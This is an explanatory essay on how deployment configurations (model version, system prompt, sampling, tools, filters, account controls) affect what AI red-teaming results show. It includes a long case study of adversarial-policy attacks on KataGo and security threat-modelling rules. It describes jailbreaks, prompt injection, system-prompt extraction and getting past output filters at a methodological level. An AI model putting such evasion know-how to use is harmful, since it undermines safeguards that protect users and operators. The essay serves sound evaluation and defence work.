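# Realistic deployment configurations and the validity of AI red-teaming results

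## What does a red-team test of an AI model actually test?

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, usually with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term by the 1960s, with a red team playing the Soviet Union and a blue team playing the United States. The term later spread to computer security, and then to AI developers, academics and government institutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A red team can adapt its attack to the system it is testing, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every model.

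Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are any measures against harmful use, whether the developer trained them into the model (a habit of refusing certain requests) or placed them around it (a filter that checks its answers). Red teams often sum up their results as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published figures are shares of requests. A team that tries each of 100 requests fifty times, and succeeds at least once on 60 of them, can therefore report a rate of 60 per cent even if nearly all of its 5,000 attempts failed.

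According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the rate also depends on how testers elicit harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how trials are sampled. Changing any of these changes the rate, even when the model stays the same. The best-known dispute of this kind is over whether researchers beat the Go program KataGo or only a weakened version of it.

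### From organisations to models

In computer security, a red team tests an organisation while its systems are running. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack, "reflecting real-world conditions", on an organisation's missions or business processes. Under a companion entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the defenders must defend against attacks over a significant period in a representative operational setting. The red team and the host organisation agree beforehand on rules of engagement. These include a threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want, know and can reach, and how much they can spend.

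AI red teams more often start from the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. All of the AI papers attacked an AI component, but none reported planning with the host or scanning the surrounding software. None of the security papers attacked an AI component. Sinha and colleagues also cite the criticism that jailbreak research leaves its threat model implicit and ignores easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) similarly argues that red teaming has narrowed from a broad exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in models.

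Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red-teaming as a branch of security red-teaming. Others argue that AI differs too much from ordinary software for that, and that the structure of security red-teaming would stifle the newer field. This objection has some merit. Many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and a flaw that nobody can patch may appear in every product built on the model, which is a good reason to study the model by itself.

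Red-teaming varies widely in practice. Feffer and colleagues examined six industry exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of the term. Crowdworkers and visitors at a hacker convention spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and could access the models only through a programming interface. Hand-picked experts had looser limits, including six or seven months of testing in two cases, and sometimes received versions without safety guardrails. These conditions affected the findings, as people with little time kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. In the research papers, some attackers could only type prompts, while others could poison the training data or run a second copy of the model without safety training. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six industry exercises, and none of the exercises led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues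 suggest that future red teams ask, among other questions, which version is under test, which guardrails are in place, and whether the team's resources match the adversary's.

### The parts of a configuration

A model's configuration in a red-team test is everything besides the attack that determines how the model behaves. A deployed configuration is one in which some real group of users, customers or attackers can reach the model. Most models have several deployed configurations.

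A red-team test first of all tests a particular model version, which the product name alone does not identify. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products in the title are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

The system prompt comes next. It contains the operator's standing instructions, and the model receives it before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps use a system prompt and that updates to it do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes a single version for current models, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats use versions that outsiders cannot read, so an outside tester cannot fully reproduce the conditions an app user encounters.

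Sampling settings govern how the model picks each next word from the candidates it has scored. A higher "temperature" gives unlikely words more of a chance, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Some developers have begun to restrict this setting. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set the temperature, so a jailbreak that needs an extreme temperature may not be possible in any deployed configuration of that model. A separate setting is the amount of computation allowed, such as how long a language model reasons before it answers or how many positions a Go program searches before it moves. Customers using Claude Opus 5.5 can adjust the depth of reasoning but cannot turn reasoning off.

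Tools let a model take actions such as searching the web, running code, and sending email. The limits on those tools are also part of the configuration. Since October 2026, the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's managed agents has opened only addresses that have already appeared in the session, for instance in a user's message, to make it harder to smuggle data out. A red team that supplies its own fetching tool tests an agent without that limit.

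A deployed system also includes safeguards around the model. Input and output filters check requests and answers and intervene when they detect misuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. A tester who missed the notice would have been testing Opus on those requests without realizing it. Monitoring works more slowly, across many requests, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic on its strongest models partly for that purpose. Account controls determine who can get and keep access. Anthropic can now ban one end customer of a reseller without cutting off the reseller itself. A red team with a protected account can keep trying for weeks, even if an ordinary attacker might lose the account on the first day.

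How someone accesses a model largely determines the rest of the configuration. An app includes the full set of layers, and a programming interface usually includes fewer. Someone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) runs the bare model, without a product's filters, monitors and account controls, so the bare model is itself a deployed configuration of an open-weight model. Sinha and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models face attackers with full access and cannot repair a weakness after release.

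Testing software fixes some of these choices before the red team has considered them. An analyst at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 23 red-teaming tools and argues that each has a threat model built in. Similarly, a bank that hires people to break into its vault gives them lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears a smooth talker. A team with the wrong kit may fail to get in, leaving the bank wrongly reassured. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, runs a ready-made set of prompts centred on prompt injection, in which oddly formatted text gets a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Fixed prompts may miss weaknesses that appear only over a long conversation. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, leaves nearly all the choices to the team, which must bring its own data and write its own code. More than half of the tools use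 an AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but the analyst found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable those judgments are.

### Five claims from one kind of test

The most modest claim is that a weakness exists. One reproducible failure in any configuration is enough to show this, provided the report states the configuration. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

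A model has a capability if it can do the task when nothing stops it. Safeguards make this hard to measure, because testers can learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have complied. Testers therefore run safeguards-off tests, in which they disable some or all safeguards. Success in such a test is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a better method might have drawn the capability out.

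Claiming that a safeguard holds is harder, since it concerns failures that nobody has found. Kaur works out how much a clean result is worth. Take two hypotheses, one that the model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts and a safer one that it does so half as often. If *n* prompts produce no harm at all, the odds of the worse hypothesis against the safer one change by the factor

[(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005)]ⁿ

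If none of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, produces a harmful answer, those odds fall about fourteenfold, which is good evidence. If the two rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. The formula also distinguishes whether a weakness exists from how often it appears. In the 1 per cent case, a single harmful answer among 520 proves that the weakness exists but still favours the safer hypothesis, because about five would be expected under the worse one.

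A skilled red team can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose its campaigns would break a poor safeguard 90 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent of the time. One failed campaign would multiply the odds that the safeguard is good by nine. By Kaur's estimate, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence at the 0.1 per cent rate. A team that breaks good and poor safeguards equally often provides no such evidence when it fails. Motive also matters, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends rewarding red-teamers for breaking safeguards so that the resulting risk estimate errs on the high side.

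The likelihood of harm in use depends on people as much as on the model. Kaur gives three conditions for reasoning from a test to deployment: a large enough sample, test inputs that resemble real ones, and results that carry over to prompts outside the test. By design, red-teaming does not try to meet the second condition; *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as adversarial rather than representative of a population. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises tend to end once harmful content appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary search engine.

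Finally, a claim that one system is safer than another requires the same requests, the same number of tries and equally reliable judging for both. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two attacks on one model, which reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The comparison was misleading because the first attack drew 392 answers to each request and put forward the most promising, while the second drew only one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Judging errors can also distort a comparison. In a worked example, a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each of two equally vulnerable systems scores one at 46 per cent and the other at 60, because it makes different mistakes on each.

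Even a fair comparison of AI systems needs to state what it measures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how far a system's safety drops under attack, because two systems that do equally well on plain requests may differ widely when someone tries to bypass their safeguards. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that resistance to common jailbreaks varied by both developer and domain, so a system that is safer on biological weapons is not necessarily safer on hacking.

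### False alarm and false comfort

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant that answers questions and can reorder prescriptions. A red team tests the underlying model through its API, with no system prompt, filter or tools. It applies a known jailbreak to 50 requests for help with forging a prescription and gets usable help on 30. This shows that the model can give such help and that its trained refusals have a weakness. It doesn't show whether the chain's filter would have caught the answers, because the test didn't include the filter. The result also can't be used to estimate how many forgeries would follow, or to rank the assistant against a rival's that nobody has tested in the same way.

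If a newspaper reports that the pharmacy's website helps forgers, it raises a false alarm, because the system tested was weaker than the one deployed. An artifact is a result caused by a feature of the test that is absent where the claim is supposed to hold. This result may be an artifact for the newspaper's claim, but it is not one for the claim about the model's refusals.

The opposite error is false comfort, which occurs when the tested system is better protected than the deployed one or is used in simpler ways. Suppose the chain tests its real website with single, plainly worded questions, disconnects the reordering tool as a precaution, and finds nothing. Actual attackers will rephrase their questions and try again, and the assistant they reach can change records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a test of an agent's text alone will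 miss data the agent leaks through a tool while answering politely.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again one model in two configurations, leaves room for both mistakes. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, had what Anthropic called the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Applying that description to the public's use of Fable 5 would raise a false alarm, because Fable made no progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking when its filters were set to block. But those tests included no attempt to evade the filters, so they are poor evidence of how well the filters would resist a determined attacker. Anthropic had separate results on that question. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests, while the UK AI Security Institute made progress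 towards one in a brief initial test.

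## Was the Go program KataGo beaten, or only a weakened version of it?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. In 2022 the strongest Go program available to download was KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019. That November, a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave reported that they had trained a program to beat it. Their program lost to human amateurs, yet it won nearly every game against KataGo in one configuration and about half in another. Go players and programmers, including Wu, soon questioned the scoring rules used in those configurations and how little KataGo searched before each move.

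### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network produces a policy, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Wu trained the network through self-play, using games that KataGo played against itself, so that the policy predicted the moves the search chose and the value predicted the winner.

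The search builds a tree of possible continuations. On each visit it walks down the tree, adds one new position at the end, and feeds the network's estimate of that position back up. At each of its own turns along the way, it takes the move with the highest score on

V + α · p · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value of the positions examined so far after the move, p is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of positions examined from the current position, and n is the number examined after the move. The constant α sets how much the search explores. KataGo then tends to play the move it has examined most.

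With few visits, the search mostly follows the policy. The second term gives neglected moves a bonus that grows with the square root of N, so the bonus for an untried move is nearly fifteen times larger after 1,500 visits than after 8. A longer search can therefore correct the network, most easily when a bad move loses the game at once, because the program can then use the actual final score. If the punishment comes thirty moves later, the search may not reach it, and the program still depends on the network's estimates of the positions where the search stops.

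The final version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo plays like one of the top 100 players in Europe without search, and becomes superhuman somewhere above 128 visits per move. Both estimates involve a good deal of extrapolation from ordinary games between strong players and programs.

### The passing attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported that their program won over 99 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It won 54 per cent when KataGo had 64 visits per move, and had little success at 128 visits or more. The workshop abstract gave a figure above 80 per cent for KataGo with "near-superhuman" search, so the reported win rate against KataGo with search varied from the start.

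The team called their program an adversary. They trained it in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its opponent's replies. It could not read or change the network's weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Real attackers could get the same access, since anyone can download KataGo. The final passing adversary needed only 0.3 per cent as many training steps as the network it beat.

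The adversary appears to play like a beginner. It walls off a corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture those stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and the scoring program awards the adversary the win. KataGo played 250 of these games without search. It passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass.

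### Did KataGo lose under its own rules?

The adversary's wins depended on how the games were scored. When two people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove those stones. The team used Tromp–Taylor rules, which researchers wrote so that a computer could score a game without that discussion. Under these rules, a player gets a point for each of their stones and for each empty point in a region that touches only their colour. Dead stones stay on the board, so a single enemy stone in a region can deprive a player of all its empty points.

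The Reddit user xutw21 posted the paper to a machine-learning forum, where Gleave and Wu joined the discussion. Many Go players there concluded from the sample games that KataGo had won. One, who described themselves as a 6-dan (a strong amateur rank), had never heard of the rules in question and called the work an insult to the Go community. The technology site Synced reported the dispute, including the argument that the tactic would bring devastating losses under more common rules (He, 2022). Gleave showed that in one sample game, a single white stone in Black's corner, even a dead one, would have cancelled Black's territory and given KataGo the win through komi, the points White receives for moving second.

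The critics' stronger charge was that KataGo had never learned the rules under which it lost. Gleave answered that the network receives the rules as part of its input and had trained on many variants. Modified Tromp–Taylor rules were at least as common in its training as any other rule set, although Wu estimated that they made up only between a few per cent and 20 per cent of the data. Gleave also called Tromp–Taylor the standard for evaluating Go programs, but another user denied this.

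The word "modified" also misled several critics, who thought the attack worked only because the team had punished KataGo for leaving dead stones alone, as it had learned to do in training. KataGo's training rules did not require it to capture dead stones inside *pass-alive* territory. Stones are pass-alive only if the opponent could never capture them, even by playing move after move while their owner did nothing but pass. The team's scoring included the same exemption. KataGo's territory in the disputed games did not qualify for it, so KataGo would have lost those games under its training rules too.

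This persuaded some critics. A user posting as KellinPelrine, the name of a researcher who later joined the team, had first suspected a quirk in the documentation, then insisted that the exemption was "100% of the exploit". After Gleave set out the definition, the user accepted that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules going on". On another forum, a Go player who had accused the team of switching rule sets looked up the definition and withdrew the accusation.

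KataGo also has options that make it more pleasant to play against, including one that lets it pass when a game looks settled. The team had turned these off. If they had left the passing option on, they might have mistaken its effect for a weakness in KataGo itself. In a small experiment, one of the team, who barely plays Go, tried to copy the adversary's strategy by hand. It worked against an online KataGo bot that had the passing option on, but failed against KataGo as the team had configured it.

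KataGo had the right rules but misjudged the position under them, and its network's predictions are the best evidence against the rules objection. After KataGo's last move before passing, the network predicted a chance of winning above 99.5 per cent and an average winning margin of about 135 points, when KataGo was about to lose by 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so a network of this type can learn to score such positions.

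One Reddit commenter offered a plausible reason for KataGo's mistake. The losing side rarely passes in self-play, so most dead stones are off the board by the time a game ends, and KataGo seldom encounters a position like the adversary's. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar. This is a poor defence of the program, though, because an attacker can look for positions that training didn't cover.

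### How much search belongs in the test?

Wu thought the research was good and interesting, but objected to describing KataGo at 64 visits as near-superhuman. That label was based on ordinary games, and Wu saw no reason to expect the same strength in positions so unlike those in training. The positions that KataGo records for training come from searches of about 1,500 visits per move. Wu said the number in serious matches is "typically in the high millions or tens of millions". Another commenter's modest graphics card ran 200 visits a second, so half a second of search would have been enough to defeat the attack.

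A since-deleted comment, which survives because Gleave quoted it, made the point more generally. The commenter wanted evaluations of systems "as they are actually used" and objected to breaking one component and then drawing conclusions about the whole. In KataGo, the network suggests moves and the search checks them, so testing the network alone leaves out that check.

Gleave conceded that limited search was unrealistic, but pointed out that some KataGo bots on the online Go server KGS play without search and regularly beat strong players. Gleave also doubted that search removed the weakness. It might only make the weakness harder to find, since a search usually stops long before the end of the game and relies on the network from there. Many other systems, including the programs that had mastered the video games StarCraft and Dota, used no search. Gleave then asked whether a win against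 KataGo at 600 visits would convince the critics, or only one at 10,000 to 100,000.

Wu replied that a successful attack at 1,500 visits would not be very surprising. Wu also asked whether training KataGo on the adversary's positions would make it robust in general, or whether "a slightly updated adversary" could beat it again.

The passing attack was weaker than the first paper had reported. In the final version, the adversary wins 88 per cent of games against KataGo at 8 visits, but only if it simulates KataGo's search exactly. If it simulates KataGo without search, it wins 15 per cent. At 16 visits, even the exact simulation wins just 8 per cent. FAR AI's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts the attack's limit at around 8 visits.

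It isn't clear why the limit fell so far from the original 64. One possible reason is that the final passing adversary had trained only against KataGo without search. The test software may also have been at fault. When Wu tried to reproduce the first result, the bare network made the same mistake, but even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from passing in positions where the published game records showed it doing so. One suspected cause of the discrepancy was a bug in KataGo's code for running matches against itself. If so, part of the original 54 per cent was an artifact unrelated to the rules of Go.

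Another attack on KataGo from the same month had a more basic problem, because it gave an ordinary opponent no way to beat the program. Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues altered the record of recent moves that KataGo receives along with the position. Adding two carefully chosen moves to this history led KataGo to play badly at up to 50 visits, even though the added moves barely changed the winning chances that KataGo calculated at 800 visits. Lan's team said that amateurs would easily spot the mistakes, and their result did not depend on Tromp–Taylor scoring. But Wang and colleagues objected that the altered history made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move, which it would rarely do. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would also have much easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The attack does show that the network is sensitive to its input.

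Computer chess had already had a similar argument. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its self-taught program AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, complained that Stockfish had far too little memory for the number of processor threads it was running. The match also allowed exactly one minute per move, which made Stockfish's time-management code useless. DeepMind ran the match again with more memory for Stockfish and a normal time limit for the whole game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had won 155 of the 1,000 new games and lost 6. Romstad's complaints were fair, but the settings had not decided the first match.

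### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of KataGo that they had patched to stop it from passing too early. The patched program could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. It was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. The passing adversary lost every game against the patched version. According to FAR AI, the patch was meant to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick, and it led to a different strategy that also works against a large amount of search.

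In the ring attack, the adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the group and captures it. A strong human player on the team found the trap easy to see and avoid. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, and its estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. The rules objection does not apply to this attack, because the capture happens during play and no agreement about dead stones could reverse it.

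But the patch introduced a new weakness. Go has standoffs, known as *seki*, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. A program that is not allowed to pass can eventually run out of other moves and have to play into the standoff. Because a win against the patched program might have been an artifact of the patch, the team also ran the ring adversary against ordinary KataGo. An intermediate version of the paper reported that the adversary won 77.6 per cent of those games at 2,048 visits, and the final version reports 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits.

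| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | No search | Ordinary | 99.9% |
| Passing | 8 | Ordinary | 87.8% |
| Passing | 16 | Ordinary | 8% |
| Passing | No search | Patched | 0% |
| Ring | No search | Ordinary | 100% |
| Ring | 4,096 | Ordinary | 97.3% |
| Ring | 1 million | Ordinary | 82% |
| Ring | 10 million | Ordinary | 72% |

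The test at ten million visits meets Wu's description of a serious match. At that setting KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, used about a hundredth as much search when it beat top professionals. Limited computing resources allowed the team only 25 games at ten million visits, so the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 88 per cent. Even 51 per cent would be remarkable for a program that loses to a weak amateur. More search helps KataGo, but too slowly to be a practical defence.

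Training the adversary that won at one million and ten million visits took roughly 12 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo's network. That much training might also produce a stronger Go program, so the team needed to show that the adversary had not just become a better player. Their evidence is that a human amateur beats the adversary, even though the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best humans.

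People can also use the attack without computer help during the game. Kellin Pelrine, by then a member of the team and its Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games. Pelrine used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, at 100,000 visits per move, a level at which even top professionals normally lose. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot. This comes closest to the test that the critics had asked for, because the team had no connection with the bot, had no control over its settings and had not trained the attack against it.

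The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, but it still beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142, both at settings the team considered superhuman. Separately, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to attack a private copy of AlphaZero and won 90 per cent of games without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from this style of self-play training and is not just a bug in KataGo's code.

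### Retraining KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. This helped against the original adversary, but the adversary learned to win again when Wang and colleagues resumed its training against the updated KataGo. This result was much like the less hopeful of Wu's two possibilities.

Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then studied defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), testing three of them. The first was the developers' method of training on hand-made positions. The second alternated for several rounds between training a new adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none held against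 a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

If the team had published only the passing attack and its fix, KataGo would have looked secure, because the patched program never lost to that adversary. The team found the ring attack only because it trained a new adversary against the patched version. Likewise, a retrained KataGo's wins against the old ring adversary don't show that it would beat a new one.

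### Which objections stood?

Wu was right about search in the first paper. The passing attack fails when KataGo has even a fraction of a second to search, and the claim to have beaten a near-superhuman program did not hold up. But the ring attack still works when KataGo uses search, even at the level Wu gave for serious matches.

The most common form of the rules objection was wrong, because KataGo had trained on these rules, received them as input, and still misjudged who was winning. A narrower version is correct that the passing attack would not beat KataGo in Go as people normally play it, and that the sample games misled many players into thinking it would.

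Gleave's point about bots that play without search is weaker than it looks, because the passing attack needs both such a bot and Tromp–Taylor scoring. Bots without search exist, and Tromp–Taylor scoring is common in research on Go programs, but that doesn't show that anybody uses the two together. The example on KGS had the polite-passing option turned on, and people on that server settle dead stones by agreement. The author who copied the attack there counted the game as a win under Tromp–Taylor rules. The first paper did not identify a deployed configuration in which its attack would win games, but it did show that KataGo's network had a serious blind spot, which justified further research.

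The demand to test systems as people actually use them improved the research. It led the team to test KataGo with more search and to find an attack that didn't depend on scoring, and the result was much stronger than the one the critics had rejected. But if the team had accepted that demand from the beginning, they might have stopped when the passing attack failed at 128 visits. The weakened configuration gave them an easier place to start. They also began training the ring adversary against an early version of KataGo without search before moving on to stronger ones.

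Wu's explanation of the first result has also held up well. Wu thinks self-play makes a program superhuman only in positions similar to those that arose during self-play, and Go has far too many positions for self-play to cover them all. Others besides attackers have found these gaps. Several programs of this kind misplayed one complicated opening, the flying dagger, and experienced players who had studied it could take advantage. KataGo handles that opening well only because Wu manually added a set of human-chosen variations to its training.

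## What does computer security require before an attack counts as a threat?

Wu and Gleave disagreed about how much search KataGo should have had, but neither could point to an agreed rule for deciding which settings an attacker may assume. Computer security has had longer to develop such rules, because the makers of widely used software must continually decide which reported attacks to fix first. Most of the rules concern what the attacker has at the start, what the attack adds to that, and what resources it takes, and few require proof that anyone has used the attack.

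### Describing the attacker

The main parts of a threat model are the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Sinha and colleagues write that security red teams build a threat model for a particular attacker or type of attacker, include the tactics such attackers use, and imitate those tactics in the test. They recommend revising threat models often, as system logs and intelligence reports provide new evidence.

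The pharmacy chain from earlier has a chat assistant that can reorder prescriptions. One plausible attacker wants another customer's painkillers sent to a new address. They know which model the assistant runs on and have read about jailbreaks online. They can reach the assistant only through the chain's website, signed in to their own account, so they can choose what to type but can't change the model's settings. They have a few free evenings, a hundred dollars, and as many accounts as the chain's sign-up checks let them open.

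Each of these details affects the test. The red team needs the website's version of the assistant, with the reordering tool connected to a dummy database. It also needs accounts that the chain can suspend, and it should stop after a few evenings of attempts. Only a changed address counts as success, however rude or alarming the assistant's answers are. Other attackers would require different tests, because an employee who can edit the assistant's instructions has more access and a gang that resells opioids has more money. If the chain uses an open-weight model, anybody can practise on a private copy without alerting the chain.

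### What the attacker may know

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued, in an essay on military ciphers, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later stated the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system". The assumption is practical because many people learn how a cipher machine works, and somebody eventually loses one. An army can't redesign its machines every time that happens, but it can change the key overnight.

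Kerckhoffs's principle covers knowledge of the design, so a cryptographer assumes that the enemy owns a copy of the machine, but not that the enemy has today's key or is standing beside the clerk who types the messages. For the pharmacy, the red team should assume the attacker knows that a filter checks the assistant's answers and roughly how it works. It should probably also assume the attacker has read the system prompt, since users often talk chatbots into revealing theirs. But the principle gives the team no reason to switch the filter off. With the filter off, the team learns only about the model behind it, not whether an attacker who understands the filter can get past it.

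The Go researchers followed this principle. Their adversary relied on a public copy of KataGo and had no special powers during a game.

### The airtight hatchway

Some reported attacks require so much access that they gain the attacker nothing. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2026) describes a report sent to Microsoft about a way to bypass Windows security policies by changing certain settings. Only an administrator can change those settings, and they exist so that administrators can set the policy. Chen compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because it opens from the inside. He has used the phrase in the title for years to describe reports in which the attacker is already past the security barrier.

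Applying the rule means comparing what attackers must have before the attack with what they have after it. If they gain nothing, the attack doesn't count as a threat, though the underlying flaw may still need fixing. In a 2010 post in the same series, Chen discusses a programming error in a Windows driver that only an administrator could trigger, and calls it a real bug but not a security bug.

In another post in the series, Chen argues that an attack requiring administrator rights does not count as a threat, even if those rights are easy to get. An administrator can already do whatever the attack does, and can switch off any defence that the program might add. Chen was answering someone who had reported an attack that required writing to a protected Windows folder. The finder considered this requirement trivial because nearly all malware gains administrator rights early on.

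An empty attack can still point to a weakness elsewhere. Chen gives the example of a film hero who sneaks into the enemy base and turns off its shields. The shields work as designed, and the flaw is in whatever was supposed to guard the switch. Likewise, if any employee of the pharmacy chain could rewrite the assistant's instructions, the chain would have an access-control problem that no change to the model would fix.

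Wang and colleagues follow the same rule when they object that the altered-history attack on KataGo assumed too much control over the program. The rule also applies to chatbots, where whether an attack counts as a threat depends on who is attacking and what they already have. A customer gains nothing by tricking the assistant into listing their own prescriptions, but gains a lot by getting a neighbour's. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, so jailbreaking their own copy adds little to what they can already do with it.

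### Scoring the preconditions

The hatchway rule excludes only attacks that gain the attacker nothing. Most attacks have some precondition and gain the attacker something, and security teams need a way to rank them. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains it.

In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), a flaw's base score depends on how close the attacker must get (from anywhere on the internet to physically touching the device), which privileges they need, whether another person has to do something, and how much damage follows. Much as Kerckhoffs did, it treats the attacker's knowledge separately from their access. Analysts must assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and understands the system's general configuration and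 default defences, but they score the access the attack requires. An account that anyone can open for themselves generally doesn't count as a privilege, so the pharmacy attacker's free account would not lower the score.

Analysts score an attack only on what the attacker gains. If an attack requires permission to read some files and ends with permission to change them too, they score only the power to change them. An attack of the kind Chen describes gives the attacker nothing new, so it scores zero.

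If an attack works only in a particular configuration, analysts must score the system as if it were in that configuration, however rare it is. This makes sense for a score that a vendor publishes once for all its customers, because the vendor doesn't know how each of them has set up the product. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), written for version 3.1, adds that the configuration must be reasonable, which rules out cases where somebody has deliberately made the target vulnerable, for instance by disabling security features, or has ignored the vendor's explicit warnings. By that definition, a flaw that appears only after testers disable a chatbot's filter would not count as a flaw in the product, although tests with safeguards off have other uses.

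Each customer can then adjust the score for local conditions. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device without an account or a user's help.

| Where the device is | Score |
|---|---|
| Open to attack from the internet (base score) | 9.3 |
| Behind a firewall | 8.7 |
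| Accessible only from its own console | 8.6 |
| Behind a firewall, with an intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack | 7.7 |
| As above, and switched on only at times the attacker can't control | 7.7 |

The last condition makes the attack harder but doesn't change the score, so the scores give a rough ranking and little information about the chance of a break-in. Adjustments can also raise a score. FIRST gives the example of a function that normally requires high privileges, in an organisation that grants everyone administrator rights without checking who they are. The guide also recommends confirming that a protection works before lowering the score because of it. Following that advice, the pharmacy chain would test its filter before dismissing a jailbreak of the underlying model.

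The 2019 CVSS guide also lets an analyst score a chain of flaws as one attack if they identify every link. In the guide's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with minor effects once a local user does something to help, and another lets a local user take over the whole machine. Together they let the remote attacker take over the machine, still with the user's help. Chen's finder, who wanted credit for assuming that administrator rights are easy to get, had only the end of such a chain and supported the assumption with a generalisation about malware instead of a specific flaw.

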